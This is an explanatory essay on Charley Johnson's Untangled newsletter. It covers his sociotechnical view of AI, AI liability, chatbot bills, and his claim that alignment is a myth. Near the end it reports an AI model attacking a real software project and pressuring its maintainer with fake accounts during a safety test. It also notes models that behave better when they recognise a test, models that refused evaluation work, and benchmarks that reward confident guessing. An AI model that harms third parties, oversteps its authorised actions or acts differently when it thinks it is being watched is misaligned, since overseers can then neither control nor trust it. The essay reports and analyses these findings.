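# Charley Johnson's Untangled newsletter and his view of AI as a sociotechnical system

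## Who Charley Johnson is and what Untangled publishes

Charley Johnson is a US writer and adviser on technology and public policy. He publishes *Untangled*, a newsletter and podcast about what he calls our "sociotechnical" world, which he started in late 2021 and now sends out on Sundays. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, institutions, rules and habits around it, studied as a whole. Johnson holds that people can understand or govern AI only as part of such a system. In *Welcome to Untangled*, he writes that "there is no such thing as a 'tech problem.'" He argues that problems people call technical have roots in social systems based on unequal power, and that working on the technology alone leaves those arrangements unchanged.

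### From USAID to Data & Society

Johnson came to AI through government and policy work. He spent eight years as a federal civil servant. At the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, he co-founded and later led the Center for Digital Development. By his own account, he helped the team grow from 2 people to 55, wrote its strategy and designed partnerships between organisations, including the Digital Impact Alliance. He later drew on those years to argue against planning by cause and effect. He has a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. *Charley Johnson*, a profile from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), lists him as a nonresident fellow there and an adjunct professor at George Washington University.

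He then moved to Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. He first led its Disinformation Action Lab. According to Data & Society, the lab's work on the 2020 census won the first Award for Excellence from the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public. He next led the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative (PTLC), which brings researchers together with the officials who buy, use and regulate technology.

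The PTLC aims to help research reach policy by building lasting relationships between researchers and officials. An early description, Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, lists ten participating research centres and argues that officials need researchers they already know and trust, and that a network of such relationships can outlast any one official or administration. Data & Society now counts more than 500 people in the collaborative, including scholars and state, local and federal officials. It matches officials with experts and works with governors' offices, legislators and representatives of state attorneys general. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses two case studies to support the same approach. It argues that calls for researchers simply to "translate" their findings for policymakers overlook how policy gets made, and that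 lasting relationships matter more. Johnson wrote the article with three others, including Erie Meyer, who sits on the PTLC's steering committee, so it is an argument by people who practise the approach rather than an outside evaluation.

Johnson has since left the institute, apparently between March 2025 and February 2026. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine to which he contributes, described him as director of the PTLC on the first of those dates and as its former director on the second, and its page *Charley Johnson* still uses the later title. The byline of the article on translation, published on November 18, 2025, places him at Data & Society, but this is weak evidence that he still worked there, because the same journal's author profile, *Charley Johnson*, lists him as a "former program director" at Data & Society. Several biographies are out of date, including the one on his own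 welcome page, which still lists him as head of the PTLC. In *Mapping Power*, an undated podcast interview, Harbath talks with him about his "leap into independent work".

*Untangled* was always Johnson's own project. While he worked at Data & Society, he told readers that the opinions were his, not the institute's. But the newsletter and the institute share a vocabulary, which the institute has explained more carefully than Johnson usually does.

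### What "sociotechnical" means

The term "sociotechnical system" comes from a study of coal mining. After the Second World War, researchers at the Tavistock Institute, a British research and consulting body, studied a large mine where new machinery had not raised output as much as it should have. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, an explainer by Chen and Metcalf that Data & Society published in May 2024, retells the case. Previously, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel and were paid by weight. They saw the results of their effort at once, took pride in them and competed with neighbouring teams. The new machines needed many workers at the same time, and the mine began to measure their output collectively. The teams dissolved, the miners grew discontented, and their slowdowns offset the gains from the machinery. The researchers concluded that the mine could recover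 its efficiency only by treating the machines and the miners' social life as a single unit, which they named a "socio-technical system".

Management theorists and software designers took up the idea. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how social life and technical work shape each other, later adopted the word and dropped the hyphen. The Tavistock consultants had wanted a mine to run well, while Wiebe Bijker and his collaborators wanted to explain why technologies take the forms they do. In his history of the bicycle, Bijker asked why some early designs survived and others died out. His answer was partly about gender, because the bicycle gave women a new freedom to travel and some designers tried to limit it. Sheila Jasanoff added the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a good technological future around which a nation builds its policy. Johnson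 uses "imaginary" more loosely, for any picture of the future, often unstated, that shapes present decisions.

On the sociotechnical view, a technology's safety and performance in use come from technology and society working together, so an explanation that covers only one of them will miss the cause. Chen and Metcalf argue that this goes further than the truism that technology affects society, which treats the two as separate things that meet from time to time. They suggest that policymakers ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can solve, and what inequalities of power are involved.

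SepsisWatch, a machine-learning tool introduced at Duke University Hospital, shows what the first of these questions can turn up. It helps clinicians catch sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, whose 2020 study Chen and Metcalf summarise, found that the tool disrupted workflows, hierarchies and unspoken rules on the wards. Its designers had built it around physicians' diagnostic authority, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output for patients. The tool succeeded partly because they found ways to repair the disruption it caused. The same software could well have failed in a hospital where nobody did that work.

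The quality of the software still mattered in this case, since SepsisWatch had to recognise sepsis. Chen and Metcalf describe sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, because only technical analysis can establish whether the code works and the system runs reliably. They argue that if outcomes depend on the setting, a developer's duties continue after release, and regulators have to look at hospitals and employers as well as models.

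In *How to see your system clearly*, Johnson (2025) defines a system broadly as any setting in which people work on a shared problem or need, such as a neighbourhood trying to improve safety or a group of service organisations trying to reduce homelessness. Because this definition starts from the need rather than the device, AI may turn out to have a small part in the answer, or none. But it also makes the system's boundary a matter of choice. Two people can map the same homelessness system, leave out different things and reach different conclusions, and the definition gives no way to decide between them.

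Johnson and the explainer also differ in tone. Chen and Metcalf present the sociotechnical perspective as an empirical method and warn against using "sociotechnical" to mean "ethical" or "good". They expect power to matter, but they treat it as a question to ask about each case. Johnson answers that question in advance when he says that all tech problems are entangled in unequal social systems. A reader can accept the method and the evidence from Duke and the coal mine without accepting Johnson's claim.

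### From crypto to ChatGPT

*Untangled* began with cryptocurrency rather than AI. In *Untangled reached 4K subscribers*, Johnson (2023) recalled that the first issue disputed a central claim of the cryptocurrency movement, arguing that spreading a computer network across many machines does nothing to spread power. Drawing on the legal scholar Angela Walch, he showed that power in crypto sat with intermediaries, large token holders, those who controlled the computing power and people with informal authority. The second issue was about Facebook and the difference between making a company transparent and holding it to account. Johnson wanted to replace the question of how to fix Facebook with the question of how to improve the wider supply of information. That broader question allows for measures such as a tax on targeted advertising to pay for local news. He has approached AI the same way ever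 since, replacing the question that the industry or the press is asking with one about the larger system.

He turned to AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In "Will ChatGPT replace search?", one of his most-read issues, he asked what makes a search system good instead of discussing the contest between Microsoft and Google. Research on how people search led him to think that a chatbot might cut short the process of making sense of a subject. He later wrote more essays on AI, including "AI isn't 'hallucinating.' We are."

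Readers of these essays need some idea of how a chatbot works. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by picking a likely fragment, adding it to the text so far, and repeating until the answer is complete. Developers then train the model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, to make it more useful and less offensive.

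In a January 2026 issue, Johnson summed all this up as "probabilities all the way down". That is a fair account of how the model writes. It leaves open how much a model must have learned about the world to estimate so well, and some of Johnson's larger claims about AI depend on the answer. The further training also involves people in ways that interest Johnson. Chen and Metcalf describe how OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to build a filter for toxic text from its GPT-3 model, and how the firm's poorly paid workers had to read and label passages about sexual abuse and violence.

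The newsletter grew mostly in the years after ChatGPT's release. It had 560 subscribers in June 2022, 4,000 a year later, and about 10,000 by early 2026. Johnson describes his subscribers as "tech & society leaders", meaning people in government, philanthropy, nonprofits and companies who have to make decisions about technology. The subscriber numbers come from Johnson and don't show how many people read each issue. The newsletter directory Reletter listed 190 issues on its page *Untangled with Charley Johnson* around the fourth anniversary in late 2025, close to one a week.

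Untangled publishes mostly essays and recorded interviews. Johnson also writes practical guides, for example on how to spot the metaphors that hide power in AI and how to anticipate a technology's effects on different communities. In August 2023 he published *AI Untangled*, a short book for general readers on how to think about AI and its social entanglements. He sometimes covers one subject over several weeks, as in the spring of 2024, when he published a series of essays and interviews on how AI might affect grieving. Much of his material comes from social scientists, whose research he says he distils. His own contribution is often to select the research and draw advice from it.

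Johnson introduces each interview with an essay that mixes his guest's argument with his own, so readers need to take care to tell them apart. His notes for the May 30, 2026 episode of *Untangled* are typical. He and Angelica Quicksey, managing director of New_Public, an organisation that designs healthier online spaces, discussed whether the volunteers who run online communities should hand routine moderation to an AI agent. Quicksey pointed to research on call centres, where staff burned out faster once self-service left them only the hard calls. Johnson concluded that routine work is sometimes "where judgment gets built". This is plausible, but the research as he reports it is about exhaustion rather than judgement.

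### The turn to complex systems, and what Johnson sells

On November 9, 2025, Johnson told readers that *Untangled* had shifted. He was now writing much more about complex systems, in which the effects of an action are hard to predict, and about how to act inside them. He said he made the change because the world is uncertain but most organisations plan as if it were not. Around the same time, he announced that *Untangled* would become a "community of practice" in 2026, with events where members work on their own organisations' problems. These events are small compared with the mailing list, and the first community workshop, Johnson's *The Four Mindsets Keeping Your System Stuck*, drew 27 people.

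Johnson sells courses, training for organisations, advice and one-to-one coaching based on these ideas. His main course is "Systems Change for Tech & Society Leaders". According to Maven's page of the same name, an early version took two days and came with a 100-page workbook and a year's subscription to *Untangled*. Enrolment for the seventh cohort opened in March 2026, and he scheduled a second course, on the responsible use of AI, for that July. According to Untangled's *Advisory Practice*, he asks advisory clients to commit for three months, with at least two one-hour sessions a month.

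The newsletter promotes all of this, sometimes in the middle of an argument. In the November issue, Johnson writes that writers on complexity have no good theory of technology, then adds, "That's where my course comes in." This doesn't make him wrong, but it gives him a commercial reason to attribute an organisation's difficulties with AI to its people and structures. An organisation that agrees is more likely to become a customer than one that believes it needs better software.

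The guests, too, tend to be allies. Aarn Wennekers, who writes about complexity, appeared on the podcast in that same November issue, and by January 2026 he and Johnson were launching Stewarding Complexity, a confidential forum for boards and senior leaders. Staff of New_Public have taken Johnson's course. Such conversations are good for explaining an idea but seldom test it, and the serious objections to Johnson's views mostly come from elsewhere.

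*Untangled* resumed after a short break in June 2026. In a later interview, *She spent hours thinking with Claude*, Johnson talks to Helen and Dave Edwards of the Artificiality Institute, a group concerned with how AI affects people's thinking. Helen Edwards had spent hours developing frameworks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and felt productive the whole time, but when her husband asked where she had got to, she could not explain any of it. He looked at her slides and saw within minutes how the pieces fitted, because he knew how she thinks and what the presentation was for. The couple draw a lesson about habits of attention, such as noticing which role one has given the machine. Johnson draws a more social lesson. He writes that the risk may be in each person's head but the safeguard "lives between us", and he advises readers who have just finished a productive stretch of work with AI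 to try explaining the result to someone close to them.

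## Who is responsible when AI causes harm

Johnson claims that there is no such thing as a "tech problem" and traces technology's faults to social arrangements. This goes further than saying that technology has social effects, which few people dispute. Someone can accept that a hiring program changes who gets interviews, for instance, and still think that its faults are a matter for its engineers, who will remove them in time. Johnson tells prospective subscribers that people who don't separate technology from social arrangements "perpetuate the status quo in the name of innovation and progress".

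### Repairing the model or changing the system

Johnson first made his argument about AI harms in relation to algorithmic bias. In the subtitle of "Beyond 'minimizing harms'" (January 2023), he asks where such problems start. In a post about his book *AI Untangled*, he compares the usual response to whac-a-mole. Someone finds a bias, engineers adjust the model or its training data, and then the bias returns or a new one appears. He would rather change the "sociotechnical systems that continue propagating those harms". He argues that this begins with giving up the idea that technology is neutral, because technologists' beliefs, cultural norms and existing inequalities all shape it.

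In May 2026 Johnson interviewed Bo Young Lee, who runs AI4All, an organisation that trains AI practitioners from underrepresented communities. Lee cited research on language models that developers had trained to avoid overt racism. The models' covert bias grew, and they rated a writer of African American Vernacular English as less intelligent and less educated than a writer of standard English. Lee feared that a college tutoring program built on such a model might steer students towards easier subjects without anyone noticing. That harm was her prediction, not a reported case, but the growth in covert bias fits the whac-a-mole comparison.

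Some faults don't fit the comparison. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, describes a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. Language models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't directly see single letters. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Both the cause of the error and the fix were technical. Johnson could still say that society decides which mistakes matter and who suffers from them, but nobody disputes that weaker claim. His stronger claim holds for many harms, including bias, but has to be shown case by case.

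### The argument against "hallucination"

Johnson discusses blame most fully in Untangled's *AI isn't 'hallucinating.' We are*, from June 2023, when journalists had begun to use "hallucination" for almost any falsehood from a chatbot. His example is from that March, when the technology journalist Casey Newton asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for fun facts about the gay rights movement. Bard replied that in 2020 Pete Buttigieg became the first openly gay person to win the US presidency. Buttigieg had in fact lost his party's nomination. Johnson points out that Bard's training text probably contained many passages in which "gay", "president", "2020" and "Pete Buttigieg" appeared close together. This made the false sentence a likely one for Bard to write.

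Johnson objects to the word "hallucination" for two reasons. It makes a chatbot sound like a person, though a chatbot has no mind. It also implies a malfunction, as though the program normally reports facts. Johnson says Bard was doing what its makers built it to do, which was to string probable words together. This matters for blame because a malfunction can seem like nobody's choice, but designers bear some responsibility for the results of a program that works as designed.

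He then cites Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science who wrote about computers and accountability in 1995. She observed that people blame the computer, making it a "stopgap" for whoever should answer for the harm. Johnson thinks talk of hallucination now has the same effect. Nissenbaum also described the "problem of bugs," in which people accept software faults as inevitable and so stop holding designers accountable for them. Johnson replies that carmakers and aircraft makers, whose errors can kill, have mostly proved that assumption wrong. Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed to a harm. Johnson argues that machine learning makes this worse because it adds steps and people to the process.

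While the makers avoid blame, users and operators often get too much. Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the two researchers who studied the SepsisWatch tool at Duke, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The person protects the system the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver, by absorbing the impact. Johnson's example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist whose long conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, ended with the chatbot declaring its love for him. Many commentators said that Roose had pushed it too far.

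Roose is a poor example because he chose his own prompts. Johnson writes later in the essay that Roose was to blame "in some small way". A nurse whose hospital expects her to obey an automated alert would fit Elish's definition much better.

Johnson ends by dividing the blame among engineers, users and the technology. He writes that they all affect one another, but that this complexity excuses nobody and investigators should work out each party's part. He gives no rule for deciding how large each share should be, though his sources suggest giving more blame to those who could foresee and control more. By that standard, a firm that chooses the training data, runs the tests and decides when to release a model bears far more responsibility than a person who types in a question. The essay's title, however, puts some of the fault back on the users Johnson wants to protect. He says that "we" are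 the ones hallucinating because we expect more of these models than they can do.

### Is a false answer an error?

Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They also note that "hallucination" differs from the human experience of that name, and they show mathematically that a "base model", which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, will produce falsehoods. They compare writing a true sentence with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. They show that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the judging task when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text and there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

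No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can only learn the date from text that states it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text was correct. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

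So far this supports Johnson. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful. Developers can train a base model further and reward it for expressing uncertainty. They mostly haven't, according to the paper, because the tests companies use to compare models reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so it outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

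The researchers propose changing how tests are scored. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent confident. A right answer would score one point, "I don't know" would score zero, and a wrong answer would lose nine points. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right would then average *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is more than the zero points for "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *t*.

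This means that "error" still has a clear use. Bard's statement about Buttigieg was false, and its makers could have trained it to make fewer such statements. Johnson's point that the model predicts likely words doesn't show otherwise, because, as Kalai and colleagues remark, any human speaker also produces one word at a time. Their paper nevertheless supports Johnson's view better than his own argument does. They call the problem "socio-technical" because new scoring rules will only help if the people who run the influential rankings adopt them. If false answers persist partly because firms compete on tests that reward bluffing, the firms have chosen to compete that way, and others can hold them responsible for it. The explanation also suits OpenAI, whose staff wrote most of the paper, because it spreads responsibility across everyone who designs or uses the tests, as in Nissenbaum's problem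 of many hands.

### Who foresaw the harm

Johnson uses two definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Nissenbaum summarises them, to show that engineers can be at fault without intending harm. A person acts recklessly if he foresees that harm is likely and does nothing to prevent it, and negligently if he carelessly fails to consider the likely harm. Johnson writes that researchers had documented the harms of language models for years, so a firm that now claims to be surprised by them "sounds pretty negligent".

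He then adds a weaker piece of evidence. A 2022 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent. Johnson generally rejects existential-risk arguments and calls the question "hyperbolic", so it is inconsistent for him to use the answers to show that researchers "foresee harm". Even if the question was fair, it concerned future systems, and the people who answered it weren't necessarily those who built Bard. Foreseeing one kind of harm also doesn't make someone reckless about a different kind. Johnson didn't need the survey, because the documented harms would have been enough for his argument.

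In March 2026 Johnson found a much better case. He writes that internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico show Meta's own staff repeatedly warning that Instagram's recommendations were steering teenagers towards predatory accounts. By his account, the company estimated how far stronger protections would reduce growth and engagement, and chose growth. If he is right, Meta's conduct comes close to recklessness in Feinberg's sense, because the people involved foresaw the particular harm. The case also shows the value of being able to sue, since the documents became public only through the lawsuit.

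### Treating chatbots as products

Johnson has favoured three kinds of regulation: standards a product must meet before release, more disclosure about models and the decisions behind them, and the use of existing law. He admits to a "complicated relationship" with transparency initiatives, and since his second issue he has distinguished making a company transparent from holding it to account. A lawsuit he reported on in January 2026 does both. Job applicants are suing Eightfold AI, whose software scores candidates from one to five using a database of more than a billion professional profiles. They argue that Eightfold works like a credit agency, so it must let people see the data it holds about them and dispute mistakes.

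The following month he interviewed Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America about the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law for states to adopt. Winters's organisation wrote it with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) lists more than 70 organisations as supporters and compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. Winters argued that everything about a chatbot, from its training data to the answers it blocks, reflects a company's choices. Johnson picked out three provisions:

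- **Product liability.** Companies answer for harm that their design choices cause.
- **Data minimisation.** The bill limits what companies may do with personal data, rather than relying on users to click through consent forms.
- **A private right to sue.** Injured people can go to court themselves and needn't wait for a state attorney general.

Johnson fully supports the bill. Lawmakers, he concludes, "just need to treat them like the products they actually are."

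The June 2026 text of *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) makes a provider liable for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. As written, this is stricter than product law usually is for goods such as chargers. In the lawsuits described in Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Seltzer III, families also rely on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. But they claim that the chatbot's design was defective or that its makers failed to warn of the danger. The model bill's liability section doesn't mention a defect, though a court might decide that one is required because the same section classes chatbots as products.

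Strict liability offers a way around the problem of many hands. An injured user wouldn't have to find out which engineer foresaw what, and the firm would pay and could sort out the blame internally. It also suits Johnson's view of hallucination, because a claim of defective design fits a product that did what its makers built it to do. But a firm that must pay for every injury, however careful it was, may stop its chatbot from answering any medical questions, including those it would have answered well.

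The other two provisions have limits too. With the user's consent, a provider may still train its models on adults' conversations and use other personal data needed to fulfill the user's request. The private right to sue covers breaches of the bill's privacy and disclosure rules, with damages of $5,000 or more, but public officials enforce the safety-by-design rules. The bill also applies only to software that simulates conversation, so a hospital alert or a hiring score would probably fall outside it.

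Lawmakers have taken it up. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version on July 9, 2026, which would also let customers ask for a human instead of a chatbot (EPIC, 2026). In New Jersey, an Assembly committee approved a state version, A5607, on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reported on November 17 that the bill was still before the Appropriations Committee. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose larger penalties of $20,000 per violation but excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm. The state's legislators therefore face the choice that recurs in Johnson's essay, between punishing carelessness and making firms pay whether or not they were careless.

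The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, many of them narrower than this one. New York's new law, which LaCasse describes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from January 2027. Winters and Johnson had expected companies to lobby against regulation, but companies have also helped to write it. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), McQue reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

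### Harm without a false answer

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Johnson discussed the plan with Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. Their interview covers a kind of harm that the hallucination essay leaves out. An assistant that carries advertising can do harm even when everything it tells the user is true.

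Advertisers want to know what a person intends to buy. According to Bogen, a social network guesses this from old clicks, and a search engine does better because people search for things they want. Chatbot users reveal more than users of either, since they often think aloud about their worries and plans. OpenAI promised not to share conversations with advertisers. Johnson reports that Bogen called this accurate but misleading, because OpenAI can match advertisements to users itself without sharing their conversations. Turning off personalisation might not help much, since the current conversation alone reveals a lot.

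Bogen also worried that a person who has spent months discussing work and relationships with an assistant may trust its suggestion of a therapist or lawyer as they would a friend's, without knowing who paid to be on the list. She expected harm to become harder to trace as assistants begin to deal with banks, shops and other software, with payments along the way. She was describing what might happen, since OpenAI had only just announced the test. Johnson is more certain, writing that these tools will "of course" spread discrimination and exploit people at vulnerable moments, but he offers no evidence about ChatGPT's advertisements in particular.

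The People-First Chatbot Bill, by Winters and colleagues, directly addresses Bogen's first point. It would forbid a provider from using a conversation to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The rule covers the company's own use of the conversation, so a promise not to share it would be no defence.

### Standards before release

In the hallucination essay, Johnson also suggested that the government require AI companies to explain how a model produced a result before they release it. He conceded that such explanations might be impossible, but complained that "we're not even asking that companies try."

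The proposal conflicts with the rest of the essay. Johnson argues there that the model is only half the explanation for its output, and that the other half is the people and culture behind its training data and the users who write the prompts. Most of those users haven't written any prompts before release, so a firm could at best supply part of the explanation Johnson says is needed. If it couldn't supply even that part, his rule would amount to a ban. His comparisons with cars and aircraft support a different rule. A regulator can crash-test a car without explaining how people drive. The equivalent for AI would be to test how a model behaves in the settings where people will use it, and to keep checking after release.

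By late 2026 the US government was deciding when some models could be released, though not in the way Johnson had proposed. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026), Conner, of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, examines a framework that the administration has kept secret. He gives the history in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also published by the Center. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models and disclaimed compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it opened the model to everyone only after officials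 agreed.

The public can't see what officials now ask of AI companies before release. Car safety standards, by contrast, are public, so manufacturers can check their designs against them and buyers can find out what they cover. The AI framework grew out of fears about Mythos's hacking abilities, and nobody outside the process can tell whether it covers bias, false statements or other harms that concern Johnson. Its legal basis is also thin because, as Just Security points out, the June order cites no statute that would allow compulsory licensing.

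Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to limit this power and require disclosure and court review. He fears that a president could use secret approvals to favour allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. Johnson is so concerned with power that it is surprising he did not say in his 2023 proposal who would set the standard or who would check the government's use of it.

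## Why Johnson calls AI alignment a myth, and what he says hype hides

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend, and Johnson doubts that anyone can finish it. In *'AI Alignment' isn't a problem — it's a myth*, published in Untangled in December 2023, he says the people attempting it are thoughtful but have misjudged the kind of world AI enters.

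### The argument from unordered systems

Johnson starts from *The Alignment Problem*, the book by Brian Christian that popularised the phrase. Christian warns that the labels on training data stand in for the truth, and Johnson adds that they carry the labellers' beliefs. Developers also tend to assume that the world will resemble their training data and that a model won't change the world it describes. Christian says the second assumption is almost always false. Christian fears that people will lose control of the world to models, meaning formal descriptions of what exists and what we want, rather than to machines. Johnson agrees with all this but rejects the book's optimism. He reads it as a story of researchers moving towards alignment in small steps, and he doesn't think they will get there.

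His reason comes from his years at USAID, where staff designed every program using a planning document called the "logical framework." In it, they set out how inputs would lead to outputs and how those outputs would achieve the program's purpose. A project might buy phones for clinics so that nurses reported cases sooner, and expect faster reports to curb outbreaks. At each step, the planners assume they know in advance what will cause what, but Johnson came to believe that many systems don't work that way.

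To explain why, he uses the Cynefin framework, Dave Snowden's scheme for sorting situations by how cause relates to effect. In ordered systems, people can know cause and effect in advance. Some of these systems are "clear", meaning everyone agrees on the right answer, so people only need to recognise the situation and follow the standard procedure. Others are "complicated", meaning there are several good answers, and experts must analyse the case before choosing one.

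In unordered systems, people can't know in advance what an action will do. In a "complex" situation, Snowden recommends running small "safe to fail" experiments, whose failure would do little damage, and having a wide range of people interpret the results. The experiments themselves change the system. A "chaotic" situation is an emergency with no stable pattern to study, and Snowden advises acting at once to restore some order. Cynefin also has a fifth category, "confusion", for people who don't know which kind of situation they are in. They tend to fall back on their own habits, so someone in a bureaucracy may see every problem as a failure of process.

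Johnson doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Solving alignment requires interventions with predictable results.
2. Only ordered systems give predictable results.
3. AI enters a world made up mostly of unordered systems.
4. Therefore nobody can solve alignment.

### A well-behaved model and a good outcome

Hospitals, job markets and elections are hard to predict, but Johnson's argument treats two different aims as one. Alignment researchers mostly want a model to behave as intended, for example by following instructions and not deceiving its users. Johnson is writing about good results in society. An alert like Duke's SepsisWatch could do what its designers wanted and still fail on a ward where nobody had time to interpret it. That failure wouldn't show that the designers had lost control of the alert.

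Researchers can also measure a model's behaviour separately from its social effects. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checks whether models reliably follow the goals people give them. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though some models often refused the work.

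Johnson could answer that a language model is itself an unordered system. Havlík (2025) supports this in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that nobody can work out a neural network's large-scale behaviour by analysing its parts. Johnson's essay doesn't extend his argument to model development. If it did, the argument would show only that developers can't calculate the results of training in advance. They can still train a model, observe it and adjust it.

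Johnson sometimes goes further, saying that "cause and effect" doesn't apply in unordered systems and wishing "good luck" to anyone hoping to influence one. Yet his remedy is to run safe-to-fail experiments, which would be pointless if people couldn't learn from the effects of their actions. Partial influence is common in complex systems. Vaccination, for example, reliably reduces deaths in epidemics. The essay gives good reason to doubt a permanent, guaranteed solution to alignment, but not to doubt that developers can make models behave better.

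A recent failure shows that they still need to improve a lot. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as browsing the web and running code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

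In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

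Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. This suggests that behaviour can improve from one model to the next, which is hard to reconcile with calling alignment a myth. But the newer models also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a situation doesn't look like a test. Johnson is right that developers haven't solved alignment.

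### Whose values?

Johnson made a better case in 2026 that doesn't depend on Cynefin. In *The Inevitability Machine*, a guide to the vocabulary of AI, he asks whose values a system should follow. People disagree about values, so calling a system "aligned" always leaves out who it is aligned with and who decided. If nobody else decides, the few companies that build the models will. Johnson argues that this is a political dispute about whose interests a system serves, and that calling it a technical problem encourages everyone else to wait for a laboratory to fix it.

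Even if a model obeyed its maker perfectly, people could still disagree about whose values should count. But settling that disagreement wouldn't remove the technical problem. If the public voted on a chatbot's values, the vote would have no effect unless developers could make the chatbot follow the result. And some failures involve no dispute about values, since neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's software project.

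Christian's point that models change the world they describe also supports Johnson's argument. Suppose a police force sends patrols wherever a model predicts crime. The patrols record more offences in those places, and the next version of the model is trained on those records. A system that matched people's intentions at first can gradually stop matching them, even if its code doesn't change. So developers and the public have to keep checking it, much as Johnson recommends for any complex system.

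### The case against "doomers"

If nobody can predict how an unordered world will respond to AI, nobody can rule out a disaster either. Johnson uses the word "doomers" for people who fear existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He thinks their mistake is more glaring than that of alignment researchers. But many doomers would agree that developers may never solve alignment, which is one reason they are afraid, so Johnson needs a separate argument against them. He bases it on emergence.

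A property is emergent if a whole has it and its parts don't. AI researchers often use the word more narrowly, for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. Johnson wrote about emergence in July 2023, and a week later, in *Why 'Will AI take your job?' is the wrong question* (Johnson, 2023), he summed up that essay as showing that chatbots are "really just knowledge sausages". He seems to mean that grinding up human writing yields a mixture of what went in, never a new kind of mind. In the alignment essay, he refers to the emergence essay as his case against "the false promise of emergence" and the fear of a rogue AI too powerful to control.

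Some research supports his scepticism about sudden jumps. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Miller reports the argument that these jumps often come from how researchers score tests, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it will score 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will score 77 per cent.

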